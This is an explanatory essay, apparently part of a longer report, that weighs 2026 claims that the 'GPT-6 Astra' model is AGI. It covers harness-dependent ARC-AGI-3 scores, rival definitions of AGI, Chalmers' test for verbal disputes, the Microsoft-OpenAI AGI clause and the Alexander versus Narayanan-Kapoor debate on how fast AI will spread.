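Researchers can sometimes go beyond a model's behaviour and examine its internal workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a test psychologists give to children. While a boy called Maxi is away, somebody moves his chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one, and the child has to say where Maxi will look for it. With an LLM, researchers can score the answer, search the network for a representation of Maxi's mistaken belief, or work out how the network uses that representation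 to reach the answer. The last kind of evidence is the strongest, but it is scarce, partly because it requires access to the model's weights, so most of it comes from small models and narrow tasks. For LLM agents, there is hardly any evidence except behaviour, so people who say behaviour isn't enough can seldom offer better evidence yet, either for or against.

### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

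By September the systems had improved considerably, but the arguments for calling them AGI had much less substance. At the press briefing for Astra on 3 September, Greg Brockman said that people might look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, adding, "I think it might be about this model." According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he thought Astra's ability to operate a computer was particularly important.

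In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had predicted that people would one day look back on the LLMs of that time as the first true AGIs, much as we now recognise ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The two predictions contradict each other, and we can't check either one today.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, since Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained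 Astra and had invested 30 billion dollars in the company in February. That doesn't make him wrong, but he gave no argument that anyone could assess separately from his interests.

The AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. TNW says Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he was, the phrase isn't a test. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in comments to Information Age which humans it refers to, what the systems should be smarter at, and with which tools.

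Marcus wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, of which a system should manage at least eight. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That test is quite close to Chollet's standard of tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

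It's also unclear why Astra should count as the first AGI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, compared with 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic subjects, Astra scored 57.2 per cent and Fable 65.0. Astra was far ahead of Sol at some things, such as automating office work. But if breadth makes a system general, anyone who says that AGI arrived with Astra should explain why it hadn't already arrived with Fable 5.1.

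### Two scores for one model

Astra did stand out on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize published two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, and the difference comes from what Astra could keep between turns.

In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes, while OpenAI's adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and compresses the record when it gets long. Working in the standard harness is like being a detective who forgets the case every few minutes and has only a notebook to go on.

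| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% (26,098 dollars) | 98.6% (17,332 dollars) |
| High | 54.8% (40,705 dollars) | 99.9% (18,817 dollars) |
| Low | 17.5% (38,166 dollars) | 98.0% (21,298 dollars) |
| None | 35.2% (49,791 dollars) | 96.7% (23,457 dollars) |

Memory mattered far more than reasoning effort. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than its best score in the standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper, probably because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same things.

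OpenAI's table put the 99.9 per cent next to 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had played in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had repeated the comparison without mentioning the different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent, which is still an eightfold rise. TNW adds that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement after publishing it, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back to 4.2. One evaluation specialist says such changes are common around a launch. They are still a reason to prefer ARC Prize's figures to OpenAI's.

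The comparison with people also comes from the test with the adapter. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra needed fewer actions on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. Leaving out the players who gave up probably makes the human standard harder to beat, so this was a real achievement. But people who quote it alongside the score of 62.7 per cent are combining results from different test setups.

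### The model or the whole system?

TNW objects that "an assembled system" scored 99.9 per cent, while OpenAI sells a model. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on, and OpenAI says the settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. A better reason to care about the lower score is ARC Prize's view that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where deciding what to remember is part of the problem. Astra couldn't do this, and no other model had done it by November.

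The adapter is the fairer condition for comparing models with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. The standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models, since they all get the same minimal help.

It makes sense to judge the whole system when asking whether AGI has arrived, provided the harness doesn't contain the solution. If engineers write a maze solver into the harness, they deserve the credit when the system solves a maze. When ARC Prize let Astra run programs in a third harness, Astra wrote its own maze solver, so it deserves the credit. Anyone making a claim about a whole system should also name one harness and use it for every test. Otherwise, a company could choose the best harness for each benchmark and combine the results of several systems that nobody can buy as a single product.

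TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, a model from July, scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Judging whole systems is therefore awkward for Huang, because if the 99.9 per cent makes Astra an AGI, Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness should be one too.

### Astra under each definition

Unlike Brockman and Huang, the advisory firm Forrester checked Astra against written criteria, which it had published in August 2025. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached the lowest of four stages. Astra builds its own tools, learns within a session and collaborates unreliably. Forrester deserves credit for setting its criteria in advance, but the lowest stage only requires a system to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is close to what most people mean by narrow AI. Forrester also concedes that Astra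 loses what it has learned when the session ends, which was Ruth's complaint too.

In the table, "untested" means that there seems to be no published result for Astra itself.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Untested | The AGI Society lists evidence only from earlier GPT models |
| Nilsson's employment test | Untested | Astra would probably fail, since the jobs include physical ones |
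| OpenAI's charter | Untested | Nobody has compared Astra with people across most paid work |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | Untested | The framework has no agreed list of tasks |
| Universal intelligence | Untested | Nobody can calculate it exactly |
| Ten abilities of an educated adult | Untested | In August the project listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Untested | Good tests are scarce for several faculties |
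| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not shown | Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, and the games are only a small sample of skills |
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth | Yes, by implication | Weaker models had already qualified in February |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth | Yes, by implication | The LLMs of 2023 had already qualified |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Yes, barely | Astra meets the lowest of four stages |

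Most of the tests in the table have not been run, although some would be cheap. OpenAI could run Turing's game with a few hundred volunteers for a tiny fraction of what it spent training Astra.

September also matters surprisingly little, because Astra's release changed the answer only under Forrester's definition. Under the two definitions based on breadth, AGI had already arrived. Someone who thinks that the models are generally intelligent therefore has no particular reason to agree with Huang about the date. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same. The distinction matters because, as the table shows, Astra can have general intelligence in their sense without anyone having established that it meets OpenAI's charter.

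### From October to December

Doubts about Astra continued after the launch. On 8 October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation. This familiar complaint about benchmarks doesn't explain why Astra did so much better than Sol in the standard harness, where ARC Prize controlled the conditions.

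By November many people had moved on to superintelligence. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that experts thought it might arrive as soon as the following year. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and several other results, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) announced that "the threshold has clearly been crossed" to the Singularity, a point at which machines take over the advance of knowledge. The article's headline claim includes no more of a test for the Singularity than Huang gave for AGI.

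VentureBeat also says that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Chen and colleagues think a system that only answers questions can be generally intelligent, so it wouldn't matter to them who chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Their critics Quattrociocchi and colleagues count autonomous, goal-directed behaviour among the original requirements for AGI, so they would say that a system that needs a person to choose the conjecture still lacks one of them, even if it proves the conjecture overnight.

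## Is the disagreement only about words?

Chen and colleagues agree with their critics about much of what LLMs can do, but not about whether to call it general intelligence. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to check whether such a disagreement is only about a word.

He starts with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? The man does if "going round" means passing to the north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once the people arguing notice the two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

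Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some word means. His test, the method of elimination, works like this:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, where settling that sentence would help to settle the original dispute.
3. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. If they can't, it is probably verbal.

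A disagreement is only about a word if it disappears when both sides stop using that word. Two astronomers who stop saying "planet" may find that they agree about everything else about Pluto, but lawyers in a murder trial could stop saying "murderer" and still disagree about who held the knife.

Whether a dispute over "AGI is here" is only about words depends on who is arguing. It may be verbal between one pair of people and factual between another. Similarly, two people who disagreed about Pluto's orbit could have a factual dispute over the sentence "Pluto is a planet."

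### One claim of arrival and one forecast

Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who describes the episode in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, was among those who disagreed.

If we ban the term "AGI", Ball's second claim becomes that Opus 4.5 outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Almost every word of that claim can be read in several ways, so we should ban those words too and ask a plainer question. If an accounting firm had replaced its staff with Opus 4.5 in January 2026, would it have kept its clients? If Ball and Cotra would both say no, this part of their dispute was only about words.

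But they could still disagree about why the firm would fail. Todd describes a common view that the models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right scaffolding, meaning software that turns a model into an agent. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills. This is a factual dispute about what the same model could do with better software, and it can be stated without the word "AGI". Zeng and colleagues succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 by using existing Claude models with better scaffolding, which is some evidence for the scaffolding view. An accounting firm is a much harder case, because its work has no fixed rules for the software to discover.

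Todd adds that even if only scaffolding is missing, nobody has built it, so AGI isn't here yet. This point is again about what "AGI" means, because he and his opponents could agree on how much engineering remains and still differ over whether an unfinished system counts.

In September 2026, Sam Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Without the word "AGI", he is predicting only that OpenAI will have a system and that he will give it a certain name. A critic can't dispute that until Altman says what the system will do. If he had said it would run a three-month research project without help, a critic could have bet against him. Cotra's January prediction of a 24-hour time horizon didn't use the word "AGI", and by November it was clearly too low.

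The test also applies to Omar and Ruth. Suppose Omar says that by 2030 AI will finish year-long programming projects, and Ruth says that it will still forget her filing system. If each accepts the other's prediction, they are arguing about which of the two abilities to call "AGI". If Omar thinks that nobody could finish a year-long project without learning along the way, they have a real disagreement about whether notes can replace learning over a project that long.

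Chalmers allows for one kind of exception, which he thinks is rare. Some words may express ideas so basic that we can't state the disagreement without them. Edward Feser holds that computers can only simulate intelligence. If we ban "intelligence", "understanding" and "meaning", he may have nothing left to say about a machine that can do every human job. Either his objection was empty or those ideas are too basic to replace, and we can't use the test to find out which.

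Banning a word can also expose a disagreement that the word was hiding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, suggests in an essay on Read the Sequences that people who all expect "artificial intelligence" should describe what they expect without using that phrase, or even "computers" or "think". He predicts that their expectations will prove quite different. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gives a recent example. Three people may think they are discussing the same thing when one means OpenAI's o3 with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without us, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. If all three say "AGI by 2030", they are predicting different things.

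### Do people argue about the word for good reason?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as democracy and art, are "essentially contested". Competent speakers keep disagreeing about how to apply them, even when given more facts, because people use the words to praise as well as to describe. Two people could know everything about a country's elections and still disagree about whether it's a democracy, since calling it one partly expresses approval.

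Aguilera Briones thinks AGI meets several of Gallie's conditions. The term expresses a value judgement, the concept has many parts, and people revise it when new cases turn up. Rival groups also know that others use the term differently, and take advantage of this. Joanna Bryson complained in Scientific American that the term was a pejorative. Her complaint is evidence that AGI meets the first condition, since it suggests people used "AGI" from early on to say whose research mattered.

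Gallie also requires that the rivals recognise a shared exemplar, a model that each side claims to follow. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. A human being is the obvious candidate, since most definitions compare machines with people, but Yann LeCun denies that people are generally intelligent.

The argument is also less permanent than the comparison with democracy can make it look. "Grandmaster" is a term of praise too, but chess players rarely argue about who is one because the chess federation sets the requirements. AI researchers could adopt one of the existing tests in the same way. Aguilera Briones accepts that a convention might become standard, but thinks it would still contain somebody's values. *Unsocial Intelligence* likewise finds that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions.

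Aguilera Briones predicts from the partial fit that better evidence about what AI can do won't end the dispute by itself. That prediction has held up so far. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4 in 2023, most people accepted their account of what the model did but argued about whether that counted as AGI. The argument continues three years later, even though the models are far better.

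### Clear from far away

In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared AGI to a drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. From the other side of the country, everyone in the car knows which way to go. As they get close, they can argue about whether they have arrived, because the region has no agreed boundary.

Toner makes the same point by calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI programs could filter spam or read postcodes, the whole cloud was far away, so people could use "AGI" to indicate a general direction without settling the details. They could also imagine AI rising smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate and meeting all the definitions at about the same time. Because AI's abilities turned out to be uneven, it can meet one definition many years before another. Toner thinks that today's systems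 are inside the cloud, so the term no longer indicates a direction.

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a blog post from January 2025, treats the disagreement itself as evidence that AGI is close. It offers the analogy that "Let's go to New York!" means nothing to someone already standing in Times Square. One commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, heavy disagreement about what the second coming will look like would mean it is upon us.

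The joke is a good objection to treating any disagreement as evidence that something is near. But people who argue about AGI are usually arguing about particular systems that already meet some of the definitions, and nobody has a comparable candidate for the second coming. The disagreement is therefore some evidence that we have reached the near edge of the cloud, but not much evidence about how far away the far edge is. Times Square is in New York on anyone's definition, whereas a model might satisfy Agüera y Arcas and still be decades away from satisfying LeCun. Toner says that superintelligence is still far enough away as a concept to be a useful term, but that nobody knows how far away it is in time.

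### How much does the wording move a forecast?

In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was an even chance by 2047, as Aguilera Briones reports. They asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the median date was 2116.

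The second date should not be later than the first. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because people answering both questions were told to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. People may find it easier to imagine a machine doing one task after another than replacing a surgeon. The change of wording moved the date by 69 years, far more than most disagreements between optimists and sceptics about AGI.

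The Forecasting Research Institute used a different milestone in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Leaving out manual work should make this milestone easier to reach, but requiring AI to beat very good professionals should make it harder.

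Those answers also assume that the milestone will arrive this century. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it won't. If their median answer is 2047, they think there is a 35 per cent chance that it will arrive by then, which is half of the remaining 70 per cent. The
year by which they think it is more likely than not to arrive would be later.

A newspaper could therefore report that experts expect "AGI" in 2047, 2050 or 2116 without misquoting any of the figures. The surveys can still show whether answers to the same question change over time, but they are much less useful for judging whether Altman's forecast is reasonable, because he wasn't answering any of the survey questions.

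### Should people drop the term?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want people to stop treating AGI as a milestone. They wrote *AGI is not a milestone* for their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2025, after the release of o3 led several commentators to say that AGI was here. Sceptics usually responded that nobody agrees on the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor think this misses the point, because if AGI were such a momentous event, it should be obvious when somebody has built it.

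In "AGI is not a milestone", Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had gone off, and its use changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have neither property, because they think no level of ability has special significance and businesses will take decades to reorganise around whatever the systems can do.

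In their view, definitions of AGI are confused because people care about its effects but need to define it by features of the system, and the two are only loosely connected. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on patients. We shouldn't, so it can't do the researcher's job however capable it is. Morris and colleagues made a similar objection to OpenAI's definition. Definitions based on a system's inner workings avoid this problem but are hard to apply, and benchmarks give companies an incentive to train for them.

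OpenAI's claims about Astra support Narayanan and Kapoor on the first property. Greg Brockman thought the milestone might have been passed and left users to decide, whereas the atomic bomb was not announced that way. The second property is harder to judge so soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that effects take decades applies to the whole economy, and a company could see the effects of AI in its own research much earlier. They accept that AI might speed up AI research without limit, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that either this speed-up or AGI could happen without the other, so a warning system should detect the speed-up directly.

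In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, some of whom had written *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus. A laboratory trying to automate office work and another trying to understand how children learn can both say they are pursuing AGI without having to explain why their aims are worth funding. They want researchers to name more specific goals and to accept that a field can have several good ones.

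A vague term can still describe a real goal. "Health" has no precise definition, yet medicine has made progress towards it, and dropping the word wouldn't improve anyone's care. Toner accepts this, and her examples of useful fuzzy concepts include love, justice and freedom. The founders of the AGI movement also had reason to want a broad term. In the 1990s, a researcher who wanted to build a thinking machine couldn't have listed the right specific goals, because nobody knew which abilities would matter or which would be easy.

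The reply works better for the past than for the present. A direction helps when every reasonable route starts the same way, as they did when all AI was narrow. Now one laboratory might work on lasting memory, another on robots and a third on automating AI research, and "towards AGI" doesn't help anyone choose between them. "AGI" can still be a reasonable name for the whole subject, as it is here, if people use more exact terms for predictions and decisions.

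Toner suggests that people who want to predict a sudden change could replace "AGI" with fully automated AI research, which might lead to an intelligence explosion, AI as adaptable as people, which might cause permanent job losses, or self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need us to supply its energy and chips. These could arrive in an unexpected order, and people can't show this by giving a single date for AGI.

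Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case when they write that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. When they wrote this, Microsoft could have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had declared AGI.

### What depended on the word in a contract

Chalmers says that verbal disputes can matter a great deal when a contract depends on a word. In a Monty Python sketch, a man who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is only getting contradiction. The two characters disagree about what "argument" means, but the customer can't set the word aside, because its meaning determines whether he got what he paid for.

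When Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI licensed its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft and kept whatever came after. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms through the companies' announcements and press reports.

| Date | What would establish AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights to new technology |
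| 2023 (reported) | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profit, about 100 billion dollars | The same rights |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, verified by an independent expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the announced terms | Nothing in the announced terms |

The 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, but uses "a highly autonomous system" instead of "highly autonomous systems". OpenAI therefore couldn't have met the contract's definition by combining the work of many narrow programs.

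The profit threshold comes from documents that The Information reported on in December 2024. As Willison quotes the report, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI's systems could generate the profits. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the requirement about valuable work, so a very profitable but narrow program wouldn't have qualified. The threshold made the clause easier to check, but profit has little to do with intelligence. A system that could do every job would have failed the test if competition had kept its price too low. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

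According to Fortune (2025), the clause also let OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature declaration. Fortune's summary of the definition shows how easily the terms shift. It refers to "cognitive" tasks done "as well or better" than a human, and both conditions are easier to meet than those in the contract.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI no longer had the final decision (OpenAI, 2025). Much less now depended on that decision, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so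 a strict panel could have cost OpenAI a lot of money.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process hadn't changed. Two months later they replaced the terms. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't contain the term AGI. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and GeekWire also reported that the companies had removed it.

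Brockman could therefore say in September that Astra might be AGI without starting a dispute over Microsoft's rights. Microsoft and OpenAI had tried a definition, a sum of money and a panel of experts, but found it easier to use dates. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that this supports their view, since the consequences of declaring AGI had come from the contract and disappeared with it.

### Who writes and certifies the definition?

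Governments may find it harder to do without a definition if they want a law to apply only to very capable systems. The framework that Aguilera Briones proposes, called DAF-AGI, is meant for people who have to decide whether somebody else's definition is fit for public use. One part scores the definition itself on five criteria. The other part is an audit, which comes down to five questions:

- Who wrote the definition?
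- Who gains from a particular verdict?
- Who certifies that a system meets it?
- Can outsiders check the result?
- Who can change it?

Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by an AI company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The standard might be good, but the firm's interest in the outcome is a reason to want an outside check.

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote the terms of their October 2025 agreement, and both stood to gain or lose from the verdict on whether AGI had been reached. The expert panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone, but the announcement didn't name its members or say who would choose them. The two companies could also change the terms whenever they both agreed to, and they did so six months later. That is normal for a private contract, but it would be a serious weakness if a country had copied the definition into law. Whenever the companies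 changed their terms, the law would either be left with the old definition or have to adopt the new one.

Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for the ability to avoid this, which a country has when its institutions can challenge, certify and revise a category imported from elsewhere. A government could get some of the same protection by leaving AGI out of the law and naming particular abilities instead, though somebody would still have to write and certify the tests for those abilities.

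Aguilera Briones chose which definitions to examine and did all the scoring, so the framework needs the same outside check that it recommends. The paper acknowledges this and says that other people need to apply the framework independently. Until they do, nobody knows whether two officials would score the same definition similarly.

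## Why do the two sides miss each other's arguments?

Two people can agree on what AGI means and still miss each other's arguments. The best-documented case is the exchange between "AI 2027" and Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", which appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", later replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In September, they credited him with a good-faith effort but wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that his reply "mostly talks past us". They thought he had misidentified their cruxes, the points on which changing their minds would change their conclusions.

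### Two chains of causes

In "AI 2027", the upheaval starts when AI companies automate their own research. Alexander expects the resulting recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to end in superintelligence. The companies can then use it to get past other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The argument depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI, so it doesn't matter much if everyone else is slow.

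In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect most of the delay to come after the research. Once someone invents a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start to use them, and finally organisations, norms and laws adapt. Narayanan gives an example in slides of the same title for a World Bank conference. LLMs are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and in the last stage software is closely tailored to each person.

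Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, it did little to raise productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work to gain much from it. Products also improve slowly when they have to learn from real use. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a mistake on a real road can kill someone.

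Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They also say that their argument for slow impact would hold even if AI research sped up without limit.

### Is self-improvement a crux?

Alexander calls self-improvement the "key point of disagreement" and complains that Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a side issue. An example with invented numbers helps explain the difference. Suppose it will take 5 years of research to build AI that could transform the economy, and another 35 for companies and governments to adopt it. If AI makes only the research ten times as fast, the total falls from 40 years to 35.5, but if it makes adoption ten times as fast too, the total falls to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like the first result and Alexander something like the second, so much of their disagreement is about whether very capable AI can shorten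 the 35 years of adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can't overcome the obstacles it faces just by improving its own design, because those obstacles are outside the AI. Alexander often treats them as weaknesses of the AI. He points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, and concludes that self-driving cars took so long because AI needs too much data, which could change. That is a good argument about learning to drive, but it is weaker for medicine, because a trial of whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes at least five years, however little data the AI needs. An AI might predict the result sooner, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to trust the prediction.

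The two sides also spent part of the exchange discussing a point they agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would take over AI research gradually rather than in a sudden leap. Alexander replied that he didn't expect a leap either, but that continuous change can still be dangerously fast, just as Mount Everest is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since paid more attention to self-improvement. In a footnote to their September response, they had conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework as correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and named self-improvement as a possible cause of one. That makes self-improvement at least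 a partial crux for him, in the usual sense of the word, although he also said he wasn't losing sleep over it.

The following month, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reported a direct test in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Most tests of AI research use narrow tasks that a computer can check. Narayanan and Kapoor instead gave an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's output, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) explains. They did this for only two papers, and before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the result in their title may not last. But Alexander would care about the outcome of this test too.

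### How fast is AI spreading?

The two groups disagree even about the present. Alexander cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and as a doctor himself he finds the figure believable. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

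Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and mentions that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing this early growth with Instagram's, because Instagram was of little use until your friends had joined.

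Alexander doesn't think hours of use are the right measure. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a White House aide could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. He also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace of adoption. They had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Alexander's counterexample is Grok, the chatbot on X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

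Both sides can find support in newer figures. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that, by May 2026, 62 per cent of Americans said they used generative AI at work or at home. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses US Census Bureau data from the previous winter, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32 per cent when weighted by number of employees. Of the firms that used it, 57 per cent did so in three functions or fewer.

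Better surveys would help show how fast the whole economy is changing, but Alexander's argument doesn't depend much on that. If a hospital is slow to adopt AI in 2030, that is no evidence about whether an AI company will automate its own research in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, while Alexander thinks armed forces are central to any arms race.

### Does human ability have a fixed limit?

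Narayanan and Kapoor argue that biology doesn't set the limits of human ability. People today differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they think AI should be compared with people who use AI. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They think these events depend so much on chance that good forecasters are already close to the best possible result. They make a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

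Alexander replies that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. He compares the prediction to mistaking the fastest runner's 25 miles an hour for the speed of light. But his reply addresses a claim about brains that Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly rejected, and they asked whether he thought they meant that a time traveller from the savanna could predict elections.

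Suppose a team of forecasters correctly predicts 80 out of 100 elections without AI, an AI predicts 85, and the team with the AI's help also predicts 85. Alexander could say that AI had beaten people, while Narayanan and Kapoor could call it a draw.

Alexander also made an argument that didn't depend on biology. He argued that forecasting has improved repeatedly, first when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters and later when websites began combining many people's guesses in better ways. Anyone estimating the limit of human forecasting in 1980 would have set it at the level of professional pundits. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improvement through tools is their own thesis, and that better polling would raise the limit again.

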